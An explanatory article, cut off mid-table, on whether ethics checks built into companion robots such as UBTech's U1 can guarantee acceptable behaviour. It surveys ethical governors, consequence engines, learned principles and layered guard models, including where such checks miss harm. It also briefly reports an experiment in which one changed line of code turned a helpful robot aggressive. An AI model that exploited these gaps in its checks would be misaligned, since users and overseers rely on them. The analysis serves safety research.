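# Built-in ethics checks in companion robots: what they can and cannot guarantee

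## Companion robots and the idea of a built-in ethics check

A companion robot is a robot made chiefly to keep a person company, through talk, touch, expression or shared routine. Many of its users are children, lonely adults or people with dementia, whom a careless sentence or a badly timed silence can hurt. Some designers therefore propose building in an ethics check, also called an ethics-review module, which reviews a planned act or sentence against moral norms before the robot carries it out. The idea is attractive because it seems to offer a guarantee. If the robot can't say or do anything that hasn't passed the check, it ought to behave acceptably even when it is alone with the user.

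### From a robot seal to a full-size humanoid

Paro is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, developed by the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata. Sensors under its white fur detect touch, light, sound and posture. It moves its head and flippers and makes seal noises, but it never speaks. Care homes and hospitals use it mostly with people who have dementia, who hold and stroke it. Its repertoire of behaviours is small enough for a designer to review by hand.

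XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) describes An'an, a newer animal-shaped robot from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and the company Mind with Heart Robotics that builds an emotional profile of each user. Based on a guess about how the user feels, it might play nostalgic music for a resident who seems to have sat listlessly for too long, or encourage a child who seems frustrated.

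ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, with a screen and a swivelling head like a desk lamp. Its users are mainly older people who live alone. In *AI 동반자(Companion AI), 위로인가 통제인가*, the Korean ethics professor 박 compares it with Lovot, which gives off warmth and responds to a look with its eyes, and Aibo, which learns from its owner's reactions. Unlike both, ElliQ takes a direct part in daily life by giving medication reminders, making conversation and helping the user stay in contact with others.

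The third kind is a life-size humanoid. On 30 June 2026, the Shenzhen company UBTech launched the U1 series under its UWORLD brand. The robots have silicone skin and a language model that UBTech built for long-term companionship. The half-body U1 Lite costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) and the full-body U1 Pro costs 169,800 yuan, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). The U1 Ultra, which has the widest range of movement, costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 yuan for the male version. UBTech intends the Lite and Pro for households and the Ultra mainly for businesses.

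UBTech counted 13,361 orders for the U1 by the day of the launch. Hu (2026), in *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*, compares this with the 1,079 full-size industrial humanoids the company sold in all of 2025. The Indian Express' *UBTech brings companion robots closer to consumers with new U1 humanoid series* reports that buyers could reserve a U1 with a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan, so the comparison somewhat overstates demand. Li Qingdu, who heads the rival maker DroidUp, told Hu that one reason such products are arriving now is that large language models have made it easier to field a robot that keeps someone company than one that does housework.

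UBTech sells the U1 only to adults and allows only adults to use it, but vulnerable people may still end up living with one. In its launch release, UBTECH (2026) lists elder care and psychological support among the intended uses and announces a plan to give away 100 customised robots in 2026 to support vulnerable groups. The company names older adults living alone, families in difficulty, and children growing up apart from one or both parents. Some of these robots are meant to reproduce the face and voice of a particular person. UBTech does not explain in the release how a gift meant to comfort such a child fits with its adults-only rule. An adult buyer may well also have children or a confused parent at home. A vulnerable user here means someone less able to recognise or resist harm because of age, illness, cognitive decline, isolation or distress, and an age limit at purchase screens for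 only one of these.

### The July 2026 initiative and two meanings of "ethics review"

The launch set off an argument in China about price, battery life and, above all, dependence. Industry bodies responded within days. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports a joint initiative on emotional companionship robots, issued on 4 July by the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation. The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通's *內地行業組織倡議為情感陪伴人形機器人制定安全規範* (2026) instead describes two texts issued one after the other, one from the Committee of 100 and one from the federation's Robot Branch. In both accounts, the bodies ask companies to build safety and ethics requirements into design, research, advertising and use, to protect personal data, and to control quality so that the robots do not injure anyone. These requests concern how companies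 run their business, and neither body asked for a component in the robot that reviews its actions.

UBTech replied the same night, endorsing the initiative in full and promising to apply it from research and design through to marketing and use, according to Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal*. Two days later it answered its critics in more detail, telling the Shanghai news site The Paper that the U1 offers emotional companionship, which it said the state encourages, and is not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. It also pointed to a committee on the ethics of AI and robotics that it had set up ahead of any industry standard. UBTech announced the committee at the launch event, with the legal scholar Yan Jianguo as chief expert of its legal advisory panel, according to 澎湃新闻's *跌超10%，优必选回应仿生机器人伦理争议* (2026). The company began to build its ethics governance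 in 2023 and wants outside experts to review its technology and products independently, according to 罗 (2026) in Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*.

UBTech's fullest statement came on 22 July, after new Chinese rules on humanlike AI services had taken effect. 許 (2026), in *AI虛擬伴侶集體下架引發「賽博失戀」，優必選(09880)強調超仿生機器人定位獲國家提倡認可*, reports that the company said it had put in place an "ethics review mechanism", a notice for users, safety limits on AI content and a data-protection scheme. After every two hours of continuous use, the robot also tells the user that its replies are AI-generated and reminds them to keep track of the time.

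Nothing in these statements suggests that the "ethics review mechanism" is a piece of software. UBTech mentions it alongside its committee and paperwork, and does not claim to have an ethics-review module. The content limits are the closest thing to one and may well run inside the robot, but the company has not said what they block or at what point. The two-hour reminder certainly runs inside the robot, but it is a timer and does not review what the robot is about to say.

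The two are easy to confuse because the same phrase covers both. One is ethics committee review, in which people review a project or product before or during development. Chinese regulators use the phrase in this sense. Ten government departments issued measures on AI ethics review in April 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes the measures as a procedural threshold that turns abstract principles into steps that a company can carry out and others can re-examine. A committee can refuse a product, demand an age limit or order a redesign, but it does not hear what the robot says to individual owners.

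A research robot from Georgia Tech shows the other activity, in which the machine makes the ethical judgement during the conversation. Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinati programmed a small Nao humanoid to sit in on conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The illness stiffens the face, so caregivers can misread the patient, which leads to friction. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers*, the software holds explicit ethical rules, uses voice volume and face tracking to estimate whether one person's behaviour threatens the other's dignity, and determines when and how the robot should step in. The evidence that it works is thin. Nine older adults, with an average age of 71, watched two graduate students act out scripted scenes and commented on them. They liked the protection but disliked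 being judged by a robot, and one said he would smack it if it told him to calm down.

The Georgia Tech researchers call their software an "intervening ethical governor". An ethical governor is an ethics check built as a separate layer that can permit, forbid or replace the robot's planned actions. Theirs mainly monitors the humans and prompts the robot to act, whereas a companion robot's check has to monitor the robot itself. The two use very similar rules and sensors.

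### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The usual terms for describing how much ethics such a machine contains come from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006).

- An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose use has moral consequences, whatever its makers had in mind. Moor's example was the robot jockey that took the place of young boys in Qatari camel races.
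- An implicit ethical agent behaves safely or honestly because its designers built it that way. A cash machine pays out the right sum without any representation of honesty.
- An explicit ethical agent represents moral categories and works out from them what to do in the case at hand, roughly as a chess program works out a move.
- A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can justify them. Moor's example was an ordinary adult human, whom we normally credit with consciousness, intentionality and free will.

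Every companion robot has an ethical impact. Paro, the robot seal, is also an implicit ethical agent, because its softness and silence are safety features that it doesn't represent or reason about. UBTech's two-hour reminder is implicit ethics too. An ethics check is an attempt to make the robot an explicit ethical agent, at least within a narrow field. The Georgia Tech robot qualifies because its ethical rules are written into the program, which consults them.

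Robots that run on language models are harder to classify. A model that has learned from labelled examples to reject cruel sentences may contain no identifiable norm, which puts it closer to the cash machine. If the designers give a model a written policy and instruct it to apply that policy to a draft reply, it looks more like an explicit agent, though whether the policy determines the answer is open to dispute. Language models also produce fluent justifications for whatever they decide, so the ability to give reasons no longer distinguishes full ethical agents as clearly as it did in 2006. The rest of Moor's description still distinguishes them, and no one has shown that a robot on sale meets it.

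### One sentence on its way through the robot

Suppose an 80-year-old widow shares her flat with a talking humanoid robot. One evening she tells it, "I won't ring my sister tonight. I'd rather talk to you."

Microphones pick up the widow's remark, and speech recognition turns it into text. Cameras follow her face while another program labels her mood (UBTech claims that the U1 can distinguish more than 20 emotional states). An ethics check can already be applied to this input, typically by a guard model, which is trained to label what the user says, or what the robot is about to say or do, as acceptable or not. If the user talks about suicide, for instance, the guard model could switch the robot to a fixed reply and a telephone number, but it would probably let the widow's remark through as small talk.

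The software then combines the transcript and the mood label with what it has stored about her, perhaps her sister's name and the fact that they spoke on Tuesday, and sends it all to the language model. The model composes a reply piece by piece: "Lovely. Then it's just the two of us." Training and written instructions have shaped this draft, but they are not ethics checks, because they don't inspect the finished sentence. A check between the language model and the planner can inspect it and then pass the draft, block it, or send it back for another attempt that mentions the sister. This adds a delay, since the check can judge a sentence properly only once it is complete, and people notice when a conversation partner hesitates.

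Next the planner turns the reply into a timed set of acts, such as speaking, tilting the head, smiling and laying a hand on her arm. 刘 (2025), reporting from that year's World Robot Conference in Beijing, describes a common method in which the robot recognises an emotion and selects the most fitting reaction from a large store of preset expressions. The usual place for an ethical governor is between the planner and the motors. A consequence engine, an ethics check that simulates the outcome of each possible act and compares the results, would go there too. A check in this position can evaluate the words and the touch together, which matters because a hand on the arm can change what a sentence means.

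After that, the motors move. UBTech says the U1's lips follow its speech to within 20 milliseconds, and the head alone has 19 degrees of freedom. A review at this point is too late to change what the robot is saying, but it can still affect what the robot says next if the robot keeps a record and another check reviews that record over days or weeks.

Real products are less orderly than this single sequence of stages. UBTech describes a "fast-and-slow brain" with an intuitive system that responds within 500 milliseconds and a reasoning system that uses models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, reports that the emotional model runs on a Rockchip RK3588 processor inside the robot. Such a chip cannot hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the slow system presumably runs at least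 partly on remote servers, which would fit the company's phrase "minimal cloud dependency". In such a design, the fast system may produce the smile while the slow system is still composing the sentence, and a check on the sentence alone would not cover the smile. The U1 also has what UBTech calls a proactive care engine, which lets the robot start an interaction without a wake word. When it does, an input check may have no user remark to examine. UBTech describes no review step for either system.

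### The argument for a guarantee

The case for relying on an ethics check can now take the form of an argument with five conditions.

1. The norms are stated usably. Somebody has written down, or otherwise fixed, what the robot may and may not do, in a form that the check can apply to a particular act. For the widow, the norm might be that the robot must not encourage her to give up human company.
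2. The facts are perceived correctly. The check receives a true picture of the situation, including who is speaking, what she said, how she feels and whether the sister exists.
3. The verdicts are right. Given the norms and the facts, the check permits what is acceptable and stops what is not. It can fail in two ways. A miss lets a harmful act through; a false alarm blocks a harmless one. False alarms count too, because a robot that answers a frightened person with silence has not behaved acceptably.
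4. Every act passes through the check. No word, gesture, touch or movement reaches the user by another route.
5. A series of permitted acts is itself acceptable. "Then it's just the two of us" may be a kind thing to say once. The condition requires that it remain harmless after two hundred evenings, or that the check can tell when it no longer is. Harm that arises from a long series of acts, none of which is harmful alone, is called cumulative harm.

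If the norms are usable, the facts correct and the verdicts right, any act the check permits is acceptable at the moment of acting. If every act also passes through the check, everything the robot does is acceptable at the moment it does it. These conditions cover only individual acts, so the condition about series is also needed to cover months of shared life.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five conditions has to accept that a companion robot with a built-in ethics check behaves acceptably towards its user, vulnerable or not, for as long as the two live together. Because this conclusion is a guarantee, all five conditions must hold without exception, in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones. A maker who claimed only that the check makes harm less frequent would need to assume much less.

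## Checks that apply rules, simulate outcomes or learn principles

Most research on ethics checks examines how a program gets from norms and facts to a decision about what the robot may do. Researchers have usually taken the norms and facts for granted. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the working systems of the time and found that their test cases either established the facts by very simple methods or had an "oracle" supply them. The five designs below date from 2009 to 2026, and none of them relies on the large language models that now run talking robots. No vulnerable user interacted with a robot running the check in any of the tests described here.

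### From weapons control to Parkinson's care

Dennis and Fisher credit the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which published an ethical governor for autonomous weapons in 2009. The name comes from the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. In a simulated armed drone, Arkin's governor sat between the software that proposed attacks and the controls that would carry them out.

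The governor received each proposed attack along with information from the drone's sensors, which it turned into simple statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". Its memory held prohibitions taken from the laws of war, plus orders specific to the mission. It permitted an attack only if no prohibition applied and the mission's orders required one. It then searched for the combination of weapon and release position that would do the least harm to bystanders and buildings. When it refused an attack, it sent the planner the reason.

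In one simulated test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The researchers had set the planner to attack every enemy it identified, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. The governor applied its rule correctly, but the test did not establish whether a drone could recognise a cemetery or tell a soldier from a mourner. As Dennis and Fisher point out, Arkin's group assumed accurate identification and supplied the facts in advance.

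The Georgia Tech robot that sits in on conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver was developed directly from this work. Arkin, in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, lists the military architecture among the robot's components. The weapons governor judged acts that another program proposed, but a mediator watches two people and has to act itself when something goes wrong. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, therefore replaced the old constraints with six if-then rules, each linked to a set of responses.

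| Rule | What makes it fire | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient's voice exceeds its own earlier average by a set margin for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | Speech recognition picks up more than a set number of offensive words | As for yelling |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver with more than an "uh-huh" | As for yelling |
| Silence | The microphone picks up no patient speech for a set time | A question about how the patient feels, or a joke |
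| Leaving | A pressure sensor finds the patient's seat empty for a set time | A request to come back |
| Safety | The situation matches a stored list of risks | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

When several rules fire at once, the governor ranks them in an order that a human expert set beforehand, with safety at the top, and chooses at random between rules of equal rank. The robot says only one sentence at a time, but the governor can add gestures from lower-ranked responses if the robot's joints are free. The governor also keeps a short record of recent interventions so that it doesn't repeat one that has just failed.

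The rules fit their purpose badly. The project exists because caregivers misread patients whose faces Parkinson's disease has stiffened, yet five of the six rules monitor only the patient. The three rules about anger draw on a manual for outpatient substance abuse treatment, a very different setting. Parkinson's also often weakens the voice, so the silence rule could fire because of the illness the robot is meant to compensate for. Shim and Arkin made revisions after an expert in occupational therapy objected that the responses should not blame patients. A separate component, the ethical adaptor, mainly handles the caregiver's side of the problem. Shim writes in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the adaptor checks for a gap between the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy and responds with body movements, while the governor deals with more extreme situations.

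Shim and her colleagues tested the governor by interviewing people aged 60 or over about recorded scenes. These were presumably the nine older adults, mentioned earlier, who watched graduate students act. Shim does not say whether any of them had Parkinson's disease. Patients with the disease took part in another branch of the project. In *Reactions of People with Parkinson's Disease to a Robot Interviewer*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen asked patients for their opinions after the patients had discussed their health with a robot and with a human. That study could help show whether patients would accept a robot in their treatment, but the robot was an interviewer and not a mediator.

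Arkin has since looked for better evidence about the norms themselves. He and his colleagues surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that sorts pills with an older adult or plays a game with a child (Chen, Surendran et al., 2022, *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*). The ordinary adults gave their own moral choices, and the experts applied formal theories such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care. When the person performed poorly at the pill-sorting task, where the risk is higher, ordinary adults and experts applying most of the theories were cautious about deception. Designers can use surveys like this to decide what to write into the rules, but the surveys don't test a robot that follows them.

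### Simulating each act before choosing one

A list of rules covers only what its writers foresaw. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wanted a robot to work out for itself what its possible actions would lead to. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) showed that a simple robot could do this in real time, for its own actions and those of another robot. The paper explains its consequence engine with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine takes in the position and direction of each. Its stored knowledge is a simulator containing the robot, the human and the hole. For each action open to the robot, the engine runs the simulation and scores the danger to the robot and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

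| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls |

A short rule then selects the robot's action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot does what is safest for itself. Otherwise, it does what is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right and bumps into her, which a simpler safety rule against touching people would have forbidden.

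Winfield and colleagues tested this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena about two metres across. One e-puck had the consequence engine and others stood in for humans. The hole was virtual, and an external tracking system supplied each robot's position, so the robot with the engine did not have to recognise anything. The simulator was too demanding for the robot's own computer, so it ran on a laptop. Every half second it could simulate about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds of simulated time.

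On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When a second robot, standing in for a human, headed straight for the hole, the first robot left its route, intercepted the stand-in and turned it aside, again in every run. The researchers then added another stand-in, so that two needed help at once. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a blog post with the same title as the paper.

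The robot had time to save one stand-in, but 14 times it saved neither. The videos show it setting off towards one, turning towards the other, and arriving too late for both. The engine gave neither stand-in priority, and nothing in the program made the robot finish a rescue it had started. The successes depended a good deal on luck. Because of small differences in starting position and timing, the engine sometimes registered one danger first, and the robot was already on its way to that stand-in when the engine registered the other.

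A crude rule such as "pick one at random and stick with it" would probably have prevented most of these failures. Winfield's team considered adding a rule for such cases but left it out, partly to keep the dilemma balanced and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on it. The same problem could arise in a care home where two residents call for help at once, because a check can apply its principle correctly at every step and still produce movements that help nobody.

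*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the e-puck's program applied the short rule by scoring each possible move. The score was a weighted sum of four items: how close the move would bring the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a human, and how near to the humans the robot would end up. The program chose the move with the highest total.

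Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later moved the design to Nao humanoids. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which the robot kept a human, again played by another robot, from harm. This version simulated only a limited set of options, which the robot's ordinary controller proposed, so the check cannot select a kind act that the controller never proposes. Dennis and Fisher see a problem here, because the controller must already take ethics into account when it draws up the list.

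In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answered the title question with "not very". He classed the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense because it reasons about harm, but pointed out that it cannot depart from its built-in rules or justify its choices afterwards.

The larger difficulty for a companion robot is simulating feelings. A simulator can calculate a robot's path towards a hole from its speed and direction, but how a widow will feel about her sister after the robot's next sentence depends on things that are much harder to measure. A consequence engine might stop a humanoid from knocking someone over, but nobody has shown that one can foresee hurt feelings. Dennis and Fisher similarly argue that simulation is a poor way to establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy.

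### Learning a principle from ethicists' judgements

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started from cases on which ethicists agree. A general principle for eldercare is hard to write down, but ethicists may agree that the robot should remind the patient in one situation and call for help in another. The Andersons' program, GenEth, searches for a principle that fits such judgements and can then apply it to new situations.

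As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the program represents each situation through ethical features, such as possible harm to the patient or respect for her autonomy. Each feature comes with a duty to increase or reduce it. The program scores every possible act on every feature, then compares two acts by subtracting one set of scores from the other, which leaves a list of differences. The learned principle is a set of inequalities that divides all possible lists of differences into regions and specifies the preferred act for each. One region might cover cases in which act A is much worse than act B for privacy but slightly better for safety. The preferred act there might be A, because the ethicists gave safety priority in such cases.

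The Andersons and a colleague connected this principle to a simulated Nao that looks after an older person. The robot uses current facts about itself and the patient to choose one of six acts, including charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medicine and notifying a human overseer, and it re-evaluates the acts as circumstances change. Dennis and Fisher say the principle uses eight features, although they list only seven: honouring commitments, staying ready for use, minimising harm, maximising good, avoiding a lack of interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility.

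One advantage of this design is that GenEth can show how two acts compared on each feature and which part of the principle decided between them. A nurse could then disagree with a specific step, which she couldn't do with a bare refusal. The weakness is that the principle can only consider features that someone thought to include. If nobody scores acts for their effect on a resident's friendships, the decision will leave friendships out, however much ethicists agree.

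Ethicists provided the human input by judging written scenarios, and the evaluation that Dennis and Fisher describe used simulation, without patients. Even so, few groups had gone further. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) wrote that they knew of no robots with even limited moral principles apart from their own and those in earlier work by the Andersons.

### A medicine reminder with an adjustable character

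One care home may want its robots to defer to residents, while another wants them to call a nurse at the first sign of trouble. Rewriting the rules for each home takes a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, cite an estimate that a self-driving car needs nearly 200 rules, in several different orders, to suit a single place. They propose keeping the rules fixed and giving the robot a "character" that the care home can adjust.

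The test case is a medicine dilemma that the Andersons had used earlier. The robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the dose. It can alert an off-site care worker, only record the missed dose, or remind her again. The check combines four kinds of stored knowledge.

- Two rules say that the robot must obey the resident's instructions, and that it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.
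- Each act gets an autonomy score and a wellbeing score. On autonomy, obeying her earns +1, merely recording the missed dose +0.5 and reporting her −0.7, and each further reminder costs another 0.1. Wellbeing depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses she has already missed.
- A bank of example cases holds the opinions of one practitioner with more than ten years' experience of elder care. For a new situation, the program looks up the three most similar cases.
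- The character consists of three settings: how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept.

The wellbeing formula is less scientific than it looks. It uses a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and takes the most probable value as the score. If the resident has missed no earlier dose, only recording the lapse scores about −0.5 for a painkiller and about −0.95 for insulin. Alerting the care worker scores the same number with the sign reversed. The formula therefore rates alerting as exactly as good for the resident as only recording is bad, and Ramanayake and Nallur offer no medical data to support this.

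If the rules and the practitioner's opinion agree, the robot follows them. If they conflict, it uses its character settings to decide. It may break a rule that the practitioner would break, but only if the act produces enough of the value the practitioner had in mind, does not reduce the other value too much, and stays within the accepted risk. The more strongly the robot favours a value, the smaller the gain it needs. A similar test applies when the rules allow something that the practitioner opposes.

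Ramanayake and Nallur tested robots with four different characters in six simulated cases. The cases covered a painkiller, a blood-pressure drug and a drug such as insulin, each with no earlier missed doses and with two. The simulated resident never took her medicine. Character made no difference in the two insulin cases or in the blood-pressure case with two missed doses, where all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident first failed to do what she had acknowledged.

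The characters responded differently over the painkiller. If she had not missed an earlier dose, the robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk reminded her twice more, then recorded the lapse and left her alone. The robot that favoured wellbeing also gave her another chance, but then called the care worker. A robot that favoured autonomy and avoided risk behaved most oddly. Its settings ruled out recording the lapse as too risky and reporting it as too intrusive, so it kept reminding her without end, even though the autonomy setting was meant to respect her independence.

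Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour on a scale from 1, completely unacceptable, to 5, highly acceptable. Of their 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot with moderate settings that also kept asking about the painkiller. The ratings are good, but the ethicists had to take the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion into account, so they were partly judging whether it behaved as designed. One of them marked two robots down for showing too little of their pro-autonomy character. No real resident took part, and Ramanayake and Nallur say the implementation is not meant for real use.

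The robot's explanations also warrant some caution. After breaking a rule, it reports that "experts" consider the act desirable in this context, although the "experts" are only one person.

### A text classifier in front of a robot arm

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, March 2026) brings the idea of a governor back to machinery. The design is for robot arms that handle objects near people, not for companionship. It is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a trained neural network with explicit rules.

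The input is a written description of the task. DistilBERT, a small language model that sorts text into categories, estimates the probability that the described act is unsafe. It learned to do so from the ETHICS dataset, a collection of short descriptions of everyday conduct with labels for acceptable and unacceptable. The governor then computes a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (probability that the act is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

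Uncertainty here is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and the variance measures how far apart they are. If the score is below a preset threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose.

The formula has three terms, but with only two categories, changes in the last two nearly offset each other. Uncertainty is highest when the model rates safe and unsafe as equally likely, which is exactly when the variance is zero. Together, these two terms add between 0.05 and 0.1 to the score, whatever the description. The rest is the model's estimate multiplied by 0.6, so the score's reliability depends almost entirely on how accurate that estimate is.

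The model is not accurate enough for a safety device. It correctly labelled 1,173 acceptable descriptions and 866 problematic ones, raised 324 false alarms and let 419 problematic descriptions through, for an overall accuracy of about 73%. The paper calls the governor a conservative filter, which ought to err towards false alarms, but the model missed about 33% of the problematic descriptions and wrongly flagged about 22% of the acceptable ones. It also overfitted, meaning it learned its training examples too closely. During training, its error on new examples more than tripled, while its error on the training examples fell almost to zero.

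Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the complete governor on simulated arm tasks, without users. Even with a better model, the design would be hard to carry over to a companion robot. The governor works from a text description, so it can account for a child standing beside the arm only if the text mentions the child. A safe pose is a reasonable fallback for a machine holding a knife, but a companion robot that freezes while a confused resident is asking where she is may well frighten her more.

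### The weights behind the verdict

In an invented example, a resident refuses her medicine, and the robot can remind her again, leave her alone or tell her daughter. Its designers have scored each act for wellbeing and for autonomy. The check multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

| Act | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Total with equal weights | Total with autonomy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
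| Remind her again | +0.6 | −0.5 | **+0.1** | −0.4 |
| Leave her alone | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | **+0.2** |
| Tell her daughter | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The robot reminds the resident again if the weights are equal, but leaves her alone if autonomy counts double. The facts about the resident, the medicine and the daughter are the same in both columns.

The robot switches from reminding her to leaving her alone once autonomy counts for more than 1.25 times as much as wellbeing, so doubling the weight is more than enough. If wellbeing counts for more than three times as much as autonomy, the robot tells her daughter. Each of the three acts is therefore the correct verdict under some choice of weights, and a reasonable person could defend any of those choices. The scores are also open to dispute. A designer who set −0.8 for telling the daughter made an assumption about how the two women get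 on, and that assumption may be wrong.

In all five designs, the check applies a weighting that someone else chose, and who should choose it is a question about norms, not programming. An expert ranked the rules for the Parkinson's robot. Winfield's team put humans before robots and set the weights for the e-puck's moves. The Andersons' principle takes its priorities from the ethicists who judged the cases, and the tunable assistant gets them from whoever adjusts its character. The 2026 governor depends on the people who labelled the training sentences and on whoever sets the threshold.

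*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes an experiment with a Nao robot whose ethical layer predicted what would happen to a stand-in for a human and chose the robot's actions accordingly. By changing a single line of code, the experimenters made the helpful robot competitive or aggressive.

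## Checks built on language models, and what robots on sale screen for

A robot that talks through a language model can produce sentences that no designer has seen, so nobody can review its full repertoire by hand the way they can review Paro's. Developers therefore add several partial checks, many of which are language models themselves. Most of these methods come from chatbots. Robot makers publish little about the checks they use, so it is easier to say what a maker could install than what a particular robot contains.

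### Five layers and one sentence

Suppose the widow with the humanoid robot says, "I don't want to wake up tomorrow." She may be thinking about death, dreading a hospital appointment, or just tired. Clinicians treat a wish not to wake up as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts and would ask her what she means, and the robot should at least do the same.

A guard model that checks the user's words can flag the widow's sentence before the robot has composed a reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which the software sends the user's words to the language model and the guard at the same time. The guard returns a label, and the surrounding software determines whether to interrupt the conversation. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that estimates a probability for each category of harm and compares it with a threshold for that category. A low threshold for self-harm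 would catch the widow's sentence, but it would also catch ordinary complaints, such as those about dreading Mondays. If the guard flags her sentence, the robot can switch to its fixed reply, but it can alert her sister only if the maker has built a way to do so.

The language model receives written instructions along with her words. They might tell it to ask calmly and directly whenever a user hints at suicide, and to offer to ring someone. Training can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. A model guided by instructions or training can use context, such as an appointment she mentioned at lunch, but it can't bring in another person unless the developers have connected it to a telephone or an alert system.

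Suppose the model drafts, "Then have a lie-in! I'll keep the curtains closed." A guard model that checks draft replies receives both her remark and this answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that one quick pass is usually enough, because the evidence of harm is normally in the reply itself. That is true of a reply explaining how many tablets would kill her. The cheerful draft contains nothing harmful, but it ignores what she may have meant. A guard that has mostly learned to spot harmful content could easily pass it. If the guard does flag the draft, it can block it, but it can't write a better reply or call for help.

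A second language model can check the draft against the conversation and the written rules, flag problems and suggest a correction. Here it might flag that the reply treats a possible wish to die as a wish to sleep late, and suggest asking, "Are you dreading tomorrow, or are you having thoughts of ending your life?" This layer has the best chance of detecting an omission of all those that review the reply. It can also recommend that a person take over, which helps only if someone is available.

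The last layer checks movements. *EMBGuard* (2026) covers guardrails for robots' plans and tests them in a simulated environment with 161 scenarios and 388 risks. The robot must meet safety conditions immediately before each action. For example, it mustn't wipe a sink while an electric blender is in it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests a wider range of responses than stopping or continuing. A robot can refuse a harmful request, ask a question, continue under added safeguards, recover from a mistake, or escalate to a person when it can't reliably fix the problem itself.

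If the widow's robot could fetch things and she asked for her sleeping tablets, the movement check would allow it as an ordinary handover at a safe speed. Only a check that also received her earlier sentence could identify a reason to stop. The Google DeepMind report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists respectful dialogue, reasoning about safety before acting, and low-level collision avoidance as parts of a layered approach. A maker who builds such layers separately has to make sure that warnings from the conversation are passed to the system that controls the arm.

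None of these layers automatically brings in a human. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis hotlines and that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A hotline number leaves the call to the user, and someone alone at night may not be able to make it.

### Half a second to answer

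UBTech claims 500 milliseconds for the U1's quick reactions, which leaves little time for several layers of review. Recognising speech and producing a voice take up part of that time, and the rest must cover both composing the start of a reply and checking it.

*SentGuard* (2026) shows how much the order of work matters. Its guard takes 36 milliseconds per check on average, and a typical reply in its tests has 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 16 chunks. Assuming the language model generates 50 tokens a second, the formulas give the following times.

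| When the guard checks | Added time | Complete reply ready | First chunk ready |
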